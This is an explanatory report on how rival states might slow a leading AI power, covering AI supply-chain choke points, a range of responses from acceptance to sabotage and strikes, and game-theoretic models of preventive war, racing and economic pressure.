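# How rival states could disrupt a leading AI power, and how hostile action compares with dividing its alliances

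## What a leading AI power depends on, and what its rivals can do

A leading artificial intelligence (AI) power is a state that, with its firms and partners, holds the most capable AI systems and the means to build better ones. In 2026 the United States is in that position, and China is its main rival. A state that sees such a lead as a threat can take hostile action against the leader, which includes any measure meant to slow, damage or coerce a rival's AI effort against the rival's will, from trade restrictions to missile strikes. It can instead try to detach the allies and suppliers on which the lead depends, which scholars of alliances call a wedge strategy.

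A leading AI power and its rival can trade places. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds human-level AI first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from reaching that point. Much of the evidence on what disruption achieves also comes from the leading power's attempts to disrupt a rival, since the United States has spent years trying to hold back China's AI.

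### What the lead is a lead in

An AI lead usually means that one country's best models outperform another's. By that measure, the American lead in late 2026 is real but not enormous. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and test them. But a Chinese model kept private could be stronger.

A state planning to disrupt the lead would want to know how many months ahead its rival is, but test scores do not convert neatly into months. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* mentions a three-month gap between frontier models, but as an example of how fast a gap can close once the other side is better at putting AI to military use, not as a measurement.

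People disagree about where the AI race ends, or whether it ends. Many put the finish at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security, uses several definitions of AGI, most of which also require some autonomy. CNAS's definition requires only human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet the looser definition without meeting the stricter ones, so two governments looking at the same system might disagree about whether anyone had won.

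Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. This is a lower bar, because a system could meet it while remaining poor at many tasks that have no strategic importance.

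These definitions matter because of a third idea, decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea spread through American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, alongside the beliefs that AGI was close and that it would arrive suddenly. If all three ideas are right, coming second would be a disaster, and a state might attack simply because it expects its position to get worse. Otherwise, a large state can tolerate being some months behind.

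There are good reasons to doubt that reaching AGI first would by itself make a state dominant. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, before gaining wealth or power from it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic and conventional military advantage would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* treats the competition as a marathon to put AI to wide use across a country, rather than a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes several contests rather than one, and separates advanced AI models from AI embodied in robots. A country can be ahead in one contest and behind in another.

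It is also unclear whether China is racing to build AGI, as Washington assumes. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and do not have AGI as their goal. CNAS is more cautious, finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. These accounts do not settle how China would behave under pressure, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a false belief in an imminent breakthrough could provoke an attack as readily as a true one.

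### The supply chain, from minerals to models

Whatever its goal, the leader needs compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. Compute depends on a long chain of suppliers. Some inputs are choke points, meaning that few suppliers control them and nobody can replace them soon.

The chain starts with minerals, and here China holds the choke point. It produces nearly all the world's refined gallium, which goes into specialised semiconductors, and it refines most of the rare earths that manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. It is also a leading source of germanium, an ingredient of fibre optics. The ores themselves are not especially rare. What China has is the refining industry, and another country that wants one must spend years building plants that may lose money whenever Chinese prices fall. (China does not control everything at this stage. Much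 of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which silicon is melted comes from one district of North Carolina.)

A leading AI power also depends on the machines that make chips. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in California. Other stages of chipmaking depend on American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research and on Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also dominate the supply of light-sensitive coatings for the wafers. Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet machines, so they expose the same layer several times with older equipment, which works but costs more and spoils more chips.

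American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI chips, and American companies also supply most of the chip design software. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC has a plant in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but neither could quickly replace TSMC's output. Taiwan is also the centre of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, so a processor made in the United States may still have to be sent there to be packaged.

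An AI processor sits idle whenever data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. South Korea is the choke point for this memory because it is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three companies that make it at scale. The third, Micron, is in the United States.

The next stage of the supply chain is data centres. The United States hosts more AI computing capacity than any other country, and American cloud companies own much of the capacity elsewhere. But permits and regulation slow construction at home, and countries with capital, spare energy and fewer rules, such as the Gulf monarchies, are competing to host very large sites. This exposes part of the leader's computing capacity to regional wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

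No single country or company controls the supply of electricity, though a few firms in the United States, Germany and Japan make most of the large gas turbines that data-centre builders want. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity faster. American developers may have the chips for a new site and still wait years for a grid connection.

Researchers are the most mobile input. The United States employs a very large share of the world's best, but many grew up and first studied elsewhere, especially in China and India, and they can leave. No state controls the supply of researchers the way the Netherlands controls lithography, but an immigration rule or a better offer from abroad can change where they work.

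The chain ends with the models. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. A finished model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it. The physical choke points that make it hard for a rival to build such a model don't stop the rival from stealing one, although it would still need compute to run its copy for many users.

The United States controls chip design, most of the data centres and the best models. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control much of the manufacturing in between, and China controls the minerals. The American lead therefore belongs largely to a coalition. Washington has begun to treat it that way, and has gathered several partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

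A rival can try to weaken the United States' lead at home or abroad. Attacking data centres, power supplies, laboratories or model files at home means attacking a nuclear-armed state. Abroad, the United States relies on suppliers with their own interests, who also sell to China and do not always like American instructions about whom to serve. Some of them might limit their cooperation if offered enough in return. Unease among traditional partners about relying on American technology could also increase demand for alternatives, and China's investment in compute may eventually produce a supply chain outside Washington's control. Chan describes the Chinese programme as a full-stack effort, running from chips and infrastructure to models and applications.

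The earlier a choke point sits in the supply chain, the longer its loss takes to affect AI. A power cut stops a data centre at once. If chip deliveries stop, existing data centres keep running but new ones do not open. If deliveries of lithography machines stop, chip factories keep producing for a while with the machines they have, but they are short of parts and cannot expand. The inputs that are hardest to replace tend to come early in the chain, so disrupting them is slow to take effect.

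### The range of responses

A state that sees a competitor pulling ahead in AI faces what writers on AI governance call the rival AI deployment problem. In its original form, the state has highly convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercive action. Coercion could mean sanctions, clandestine operations or further escalation, up to conventional strikes. On this view, a great power is unlikely to acquiesce and coercion could be catastrophic, so an agreement is the least bad choice, although nobody has shown that the parties could trust one another to keep it.

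RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence) offers a different typology, focused on preventive actions that undermine an opponent's AI development. It draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what makes leaders more or less likely to attack.

The two lists diverge in three ways that matter here:

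- The problem of rival deployment arises before anyone has advanced AI. RAND also considers the winner, who has AGI and now faces challengers. The state with the most to protect may thus be the one that takes hostile action. CNAS cuts time more finely, into a phase when both states pursue AGI, one when a single state is on the cusp, one when a single state has it, and one when both do, and concedes that these could blur together if nobody can observe AGI arriving.
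- The three-way list assumes that the worried state knows how far its rival has got. That is a strong assumption. In the late 1950s the United States credited the Soviet Union with far more missiles than it had. RAND puts uncertainty near the centre, and thinks it could work in either direction: ignorance of what AGI will do might make a preventive attack more tempting, or might put leaders off great risks for the sake of a danger they cannot size up.
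- Peaceful choices have equal standing in the three-way list, whereas RAND's attention goes to preventive action.

Both lists take the opposing AI programme as the thing to act on. Neither framing is a natural home for the idea that a rival might get further by acting on the programme's foreign suppliers. The three-way list also has no separate entry for ordinary catching up. Putting the two together and filling those gaps gives nine responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe, with coalition-splitting last because it does not belong on the same scale:

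- Acceptance. States have swallowed worse than a rival's software. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it acquired the atomic bomb, nor when it acquired the hydrogen bomb. A state can also accept the rival's progress and prepare for it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose this for the United States: make the AI ecosystem more resilient, develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and neither try to win the race nor try to slow it. A state that is behind could adopt much of the same plan.
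- Catching up, by building domestic chips, power and models or by spreading existing AI through the economy faster than the leader does.
- Negotiation. An agreement could say when a state may deploy advanced AI, what safety tests the system must pass first and which uses are off limits. Inspectors might count chips and watch the electricity consumption of data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are sceptical of traditional arms control for AI, because civilian and military systems look alike and telling them apart would mean prying into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI recognisable.
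- Economic pressure, which means withholding goods, finance or access to cloud computing. The United States has the larger arsenal, thanks to the dollar and its technology firms. China has its minerals and its market.
- Espionage. Stealing a model or a design helps the thief catch up but, taken alone, does not slow the victim by a day.
- Sabotage, or covert damage to a programme, whether through people or through computer networks. A related kind of covert operation goes after public support for the programme, with leaks and false stories.
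- Military signalling: deployments, exercises and warnings that show a readiness to use force without using it.
- Attack, meaning open force against the facilities that a rival's AI needs.
- Dividing the leader's coalition, through concessions, pressure or some mixture of the two, so that its members withhold what the leader cannot make for itself.

Hostile measures form an escalation ladder, ranked from economic pressure, the mildest, to attack, the most severe. Dividing a coalition has no fixed place on the ladder because it can involve favours, threats or both. A state might offer one of the leader's allies better trade terms for staying neutral, or threaten that ally with a boycott. States can also combine responses, such as negotiating while spying. Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of sabotage into a standing deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

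### Five criteria for comparing them

Saying that one of these responses works better than another means almost nothing without criteria for comparing them. Five cover most of what a government would have to weigh.

Speed is the time between the decision to act and the first effect on the rival's AI. It matters most to a government that thinks it has little time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who thought AGI would reward the first mover wanted more aggressive measures, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Advisers who think time is short may therefore reject a slow option even if it is the better one.

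The delay is the time between when the target would have reached some capability and when it actually does. Nobody can observe the first date, so every figure for the delay is an estimate. The estimate also has to be corrected for the damage that the acting state does to itself. In an invented example, a leader is six months ahead of its rival. If the rival delays the leader by nine months without slowing its own programme, it ends up three months ahead. If the same action also sets the rival back four months, through retaliation or lost trade, the leader is still one month ahead. The delay can also shrink later, if the target finds new suppliers, or even reverse, if the target builds an industry that it would not otherwise have built.

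The visibility of a hostile act depends on whether the target notices it and whether the target can tell who was responsible. Mueller observes that a large physical strike would be obvious, while a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden, which makes it hard to deter by threatening punishment. Secrecy can also work against the state that acts, because a warning fails if nobody notices it, and a government that conceals its role cannot easily say what it wants in return for stopping.

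Reversibility is whether the acting state can undo the measure. A government can lift sanctions, which makes them useful in bargaining. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, traded sanctions relief for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. But sanctions relief can also be reversed. The United States later left the agreement and reimposed sanctions, which gives future targets a reason to discount such offers. A state cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or the theft of a design. The target's recovery is a separate matter and belongs under the size of the delay.

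Risk of escalation is the chance that a measure sets off a more severe exchange than the acting state intended, possibly including war. It depends on both the damage done and how the target interprets the measure. For example, a laboratory that discovers an intruder in its network may find it hard to tell whether the intruder plans only to copy files or to destroy them.

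## Why a state might act before a rival gets ahead

The more severe hostile measures could start a war, but a government that expects to be weaker later may take that risk. Attacking for this reason is preventive action, whereas a state pre-empts when it believes the other side is about to attack. Writers on AI often say "pre-emptive" when they mean "preventive". The difference matters because a state can have a motive for preventive action even if its rival has no plan to attack anyone.

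### The promise a rising state cannot make

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on a similar division of whatever is at stake without fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do this, and found two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and revealing its plans would have made it harder for Japan to win. A state with a powerful AI system for cyber operations would have much the same problem.

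The other reason is a commitment problem. Two states may agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants, and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. They are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. The model needs four quantities:

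- p1 is A's chance of winning a war in the first year.
- p2 is A's chance of winning in any later year, and is higher than p1.
- c is what a war costs B, in the same units as the stake.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and the whole stake for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

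If B fights in the first year, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so fighting is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c. If B waits, A will demand as much in the second year as B will accept rather than fight, which is p2 + c(1 − δ). B then keeps 1 − p2 − c(1 − δ) in that year and every year after. A can make waiting more attractive by leaving B the whole stake in the first year. It can do no more than that, because nothing binds it to be generous later. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − p2 − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms shows that B does better to fight when

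δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ = 0.9 and the two states start as equals, with p1 = 0.5. If A's chance of winning then rises to 0.56, the left side is 0.504 − 0.5 = 0.004. The right side is 0.01c, so B fights only if its losses from war, c, are below 0.4. That is 4% of the stake's total value, and few wars cause losses that small.

If A's chance rises to 0.9 instead, the left side is 0.31, and Fearon's printed condition implies that B fights at any cost c below 31. This can't be right, since the whole stake is worth only 10. The error arises because the algebra allows A to demand more than the whole stake in later years, which would leave B with a negative share. A can take at most the whole stake, and it does so from the second year on if c is above 1. Waiting is then worth 1 to B and fighting is worth 5 − c, so B fights at any cost below 4.

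Small shifts don't cause war in this model, even if war costs nothing. With these numbers A's chance has to rise past about 0.556, because up to that point one year of holding the whole stake makes up for B's later losses. If war costs B more than 4, B won't fight however large the shift is, because it would rather lose everything from next year on. A nuclear war would surely cost more than that. Sabotage or a cyberattack might cost much less if it doesn't lead to a nuclear war, so the commitment problem explains limited attacks between nuclear powers better than all-out ones.

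The speed of the shift also matters. In Fearon's model, state A gains all its strength at once, whereas a slow rise would give it many chances to compensate state B along the way. Powell (2006) argued that Fearon's commitment problems share one basic mechanism, a shift in power too large and fast for any bargain to accommodate.

B attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might never have invaded, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself. A Chinese government could reason the same way if it expected a United States with far better AI to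 dictate terms on trade or Taiwan, even if it didn't expect an American invasion.

In principle, A can reduce B's reason to attack by reliably handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, and A may prefer this to being attacked. European powers sometimes did this with territory. An AI leader could try to do it with technology, but the transfer would have to be irreversible. Publishing model weights would meet that condition because nobody can recall them, whereas the leader could switch off access to a model on its own cloud.

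### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

States in Fearon's model know how power will shift, but governments watching a rival's AI programme have to guess. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 or might stay at 0.5. If war costs B 1, then by the same arithmetic B fights once it thinks the probability of the shift is above one in six. If war costs B 3, the threshold is four in nine. Both thresholds are below one half, so B may attack to prevent a shift that it thinks will probably not happen.

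*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) adds that a rising state often chooses to rise, because most large, fast shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can decide against. If its rivals can see the investment, they can threaten war in response, and the threat keeps the peace. If they can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The paper's least intuitive result is that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against a target that is not arming. Its example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

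AI programmes are partly visible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that states can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing or who controls a given data centre, since one country may operate a site in another. Better algorithms also let a state get more from the same chips. A rival can watch a large building programme and respond to it, much as in the peaceful version of Debs and Monteiro's model. A breakthrough inside existing data centres would look more like secret arming.

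The strategic position in AI could change within weeks or months, whereas Washington and Moscow had years to develop deterrence doctrines, military contacts and confidence-building measures. Brundage thinks this makes an attack more likely than Cold War experience would suggest. If a state believed a rival was close to AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first might become overwhelming, even if the state had incomplete information.

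Kreps argues the opposite in the same volume. She says great powers get into crises mainly because they misread each other, and AGI could help by simulating how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade. She thinks a long period in which everyone expects powerful AI and nobody can see who has it would be worse than fast progress with some agreed transparency. She concedes that a state that opens up its programme while its rival stays secret may be worse off. Better forecasts could prevent a war caused by a misreading, or an attack on a programme that posed no threat. They would not solve Fearon's commitment problem, in which both states forecast perfectly and fight because of what they foresee.

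### What raises or lowers the pressure to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AGI. RAND later published a version of the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The main findings are the same, but the working paper covers preventive war, while the RAND version covers the broader category of preventive military action, which can include a strike that does not lead to war. Each of the four variables in the RAND framework, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, corresponds to something in Fearon's model.

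Whether a state attacks depends first on how much its leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. An attack is most likely if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders may hold some of these beliefs without the others. A leader who accepts that AGI will be enormously powerful might still expect to have it a year after the rival does, and would then have much less reason to fight.

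The decision also depends on how well the available preventive strategies would work. Fearon's model favours the attacker because it assumes that winning the war settles the matter for good, whereas a raid on data centres might only delay the target. If the target could rebuild in a year, the attacker would have suffered the full consequences of the raid for one year's delay, and would then face the same decision against a target that had learned to protect itself.

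The costs of those strategies, c in Fearon's model, include retaliation, lost trade and the chance of a nuclear exchange. A government therefore has to weigh a covert operation that might fail against an open strike that might do more damage and provoke a stronger response.

The last variable is whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes excesses by the rival that fall short of armed conflict. In Fearon's model, state A always takes everything its strength allows. Real governments sometimes settle for less, and a state that expects its rival to do so can wait.

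Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A monopolist that a rival is about to catch up with is in decline, which makes it state B in Fearon's model. Suppose it would win a war 90% of the time now and 50% of the time once its rival catches up. With δ still at 0.9, fighting now is worth 9 − c, so it would fight at any cost below 8. In the earlier example, the state that was about to fall behind would fight only at costs below 4. The shift in power is the same size in both cases, but the monopolist would accept twice the cost because it is much more likely to win.

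A monopolist would also know that AGI works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a prediction. But the monopolist might have to keep attacking, since each new challenger would know that AGI can be built. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States, as the current leader, has to consider its own temptation to attack as well as China's.

"Unlikely" is a judgement, because no state has ever had AGI and there is no frequency to measure. It fits the framework, in which a leader must believe that the shift in power will be large, fast and lasting, that an attack would work without unacceptable losses, and that the rival would abuse its strength. Doubt about any of these weakens the case for attacking. Burdette and three colleagues took a similar view in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to RAND, the article lists preventive war among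 six ways in which AI could lead to war and argues that war probably won't come.

Import AI concludes that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, even though telling them seems obviously right.

### Whether racing invites an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point to argue against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They add that such an advantage would require the new system to defeat nuclear deterrence. It would also require a very sudden jump in capability, because with gradual progress other states could keep up or interfere. If all this is true, China and Russia would see an American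 project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to stop it before it finished.

An attack on the United States might bring nuclear retaliation, which would threaten the attacker's existence just as much. Katzke and Futerman reply that the attacker might expect a limited attack to stay limited, because neither side would want a nuclear war. It might prefer the risk of escalation to the certainty of losing its deterrent permanently. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the attacker would have to believe that Washington would show restraint after losing the project it had staked its security on, and also that the attack would destroy enough to remove the American lead.

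They accept that a race need not invite attack if the adversaries don't understand what is at stake, if the project stays secret, or if the adversaries think they can win. They consider secrecy close to impossible at the scale required. The other two exceptions may describe the present fairly well, since Chinese policymakers do not appear to treat AGI as their main goal and the American lead is small enough for China to hope to close it. A growing lead would remove both exceptions, because the rival would have less hope of winning and more reason to pay attention.

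A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, starts from Fearon's work and also finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. These arguments differ from Burdette and Demelash's low estimate mostly because they start from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow if governments held the racers' beliefs. Burdette and Demelash agree that those beliefs are the dangerous ones, but judge the overall probability of war to be low.

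In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked what the United States could do about foreign fears, whether or not they are justified. They doubt that AI will make a decisive strategic advantage possible, but a government might still worry that the United States would use one to end its country's independence, which they call "trampling". The United States could try to make a credible promise not to trample anyone. It would need to do so even though the American AI companies are privately owned, because Chinese military researchers wrote about Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

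Such a promise faces Fearon's problem in an extreme form. A president could publicly declare that the United States will respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But unless that damage outweighed everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance, such a government could make the same declaration and break it once it had the advantage. American voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary. And a sincere government can be replaced, or change its mind once it has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make trampling other countries' sovereignty difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that does not exist.

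They find more hope in the adversary's uncertainty. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample others. If the adversary gave each of these an even chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would put the danger at one in eight. If a partly convincing promise of restraint halved the last probability, the danger would fall to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The adversary might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would need to hold only until it caught up.

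In Patell and Guest's account, uncertainty makes an attack less attractive, while in Debs and Monteiro's it can cause one. They can both be right because they discuss different kinds of uncertainty. A government that is unsure whether AI can make any state dominant expects less of a threat from a rival. But if it is unsure what the rival is hiding, the rival has an opportunity to cheat, and a nervous government has to allow for that.

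### Two games with different moves

A power shift becomes more likely if both sides hurry. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models the decision to hurry. Two identical countries choose at the same time between baseline development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. One country will reach AGI first and get a benefit A, and the other will get a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below 0.5. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost on both, for example from AI that escapes human control. This shared cost is written k here, because c already stands for the cost of war.

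A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than k, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the gain is less than k, the game is a coordination game, in which two countries that both hold back have no reason to change. In an invented case where A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if k is below 2 and a coordination game if k is above 2.

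| Choices | Payoffs if k = 1 | Payoffs if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

Even when k is 3, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Mutual acceleration therefore remains stable, and restraint requires each country to be confident that the other will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. They think the race to superintelligence is one because they judge racing to be so dangerous. Both papers suggest verification as a way to provide the missing confidence.

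The result depends heavily on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further risk. Suppose instead that acceleration by one country lowers each country's payoff by 1, but acceleration by both lowers it by 3.5. A country facing an accelerating rival would get 2.5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back, so it would hold back. Each would still prefer to be the only one accelerating, so the game would be chicken. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, along with the assumptions that the two countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks.

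In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is likely to take many rounds, because the ordinary returns on AI then matter more than the final prize. It is hardest when AGI seems close. But the countries can only choose how fast to build, and neither can damage the other's programme, so the model can be used to explain why two states race but not to predict whether the loser would attack.

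In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In his basic game, played once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible only after he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

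Sabotage cannot be a dominant strategy for a state that cares only about its own growth if sabotage lowers that growth and the state gains nothing from its rival's losses. Suppose that sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 3. A state that cares only about its own growth would lose 1, so it leaves its rival alone. A state that also gives full weight to the gap between them loses 1 but gains 2 on the gap, so it comes out ahead by 1 whatever the other side does. That advantage would disappear if the saboteur expected retaliation to lower its growth by more than 0.5, because retaliation would also narrow the gap. Retaliation is impossible in a game played once with both sides moving at the same time. Mutual sabotage therefore seems most plausible when states care a great deal about relative position and expect no retaliation. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening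 sabotage instead assume that the target will notice the threat and change course.

Repetition usually helps cooperation, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment later. It helps in Abraham and colleagues' model if the players are patient enough, but Root finds that repetition makes matters worse. Fearon gives an example where it doesn't help. Two gunslingers would both prefer to live in peace, but neither can rely on punishing the other later, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate. Sabotage that permanently ended a country's AI programme would be a similar case. If it only delayed the programme by a few months, the country could still respond, and the threat of punishment would again give its rival some reason to cooperate.

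### How advisers reacted in an exercise

The models assume that governments know their payoffs, but participants in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe spent much of their effort trying to work them out. RAND ran the scenario, Two Moonshots, six times, with someone playing the US national security adviser to lead the discussion. In the first turn, US intelligence reported that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

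Participants often recommended helping American developers through capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China, partly because they expected different rewards for the first mover and partly because they had different priorities. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Abraham and colleagues' model includes a similar comparison between the first mover's reward and the shared cost, but it gives both countries the same estimates, while these advisers could not agree on them within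 one government.

The participants also wanted a quick way to judge whether an AGI claim was true and whether the advantage would last. A government without such a method might have to decide whether to take hostile action based on claims from a company asking it for money, or on an intelligence report about a programme that had barely started.

Six runs cannot show how often a real government would choose to attack. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds, and that they strongly bias players toward action. *Two Moonshots* also put its participants on the American side, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. It is better evidence of how differently advisers can reason from the same facts.

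## Economic pressure and the denial of supplies

Economic pressure is the mildest hostile measure, and governments use it more and more. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in place worldwide in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier.

A government can use economic pressure for denial or coercion. Denial works if the target has to go without something it needs, such as chips, whatever its leaders decide. Coercion depends on those leaders changing a policy to end or avoid the pressure.

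*International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) sets out three conditions for successful coercion. The sender has to impose heavy costs and bear its own costs for longer than the target can hold out. The target has to believe that complying will get the measures lifted. And the target must be unable to get the same goods, money or technology elsewhere. Denial can work without the promise of relief, but it then gives the target no reason to make concessions. Iacoviello points out that nobody expects the United States to lift its limits on chipmaking technology, whatever China does. China therefore has nothing to gain by making concessions over them, and a strong reason to develop its own technology.

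### When a choke point gives leverage

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why some states can apply this kind of pressure far beyond their borders. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have many more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). They call the use of either effect to coerce other states "weaponized interdependence."

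A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can make private companies obey. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies could use the messaging system both to monitor banks and to cut them off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out.

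American pressure on Iran worked through such a hub. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Eric Lorber describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in American financial markets and in Iran. Many left Iran. The United States has similar authority over AI chips through its chip designers and toolmakers.

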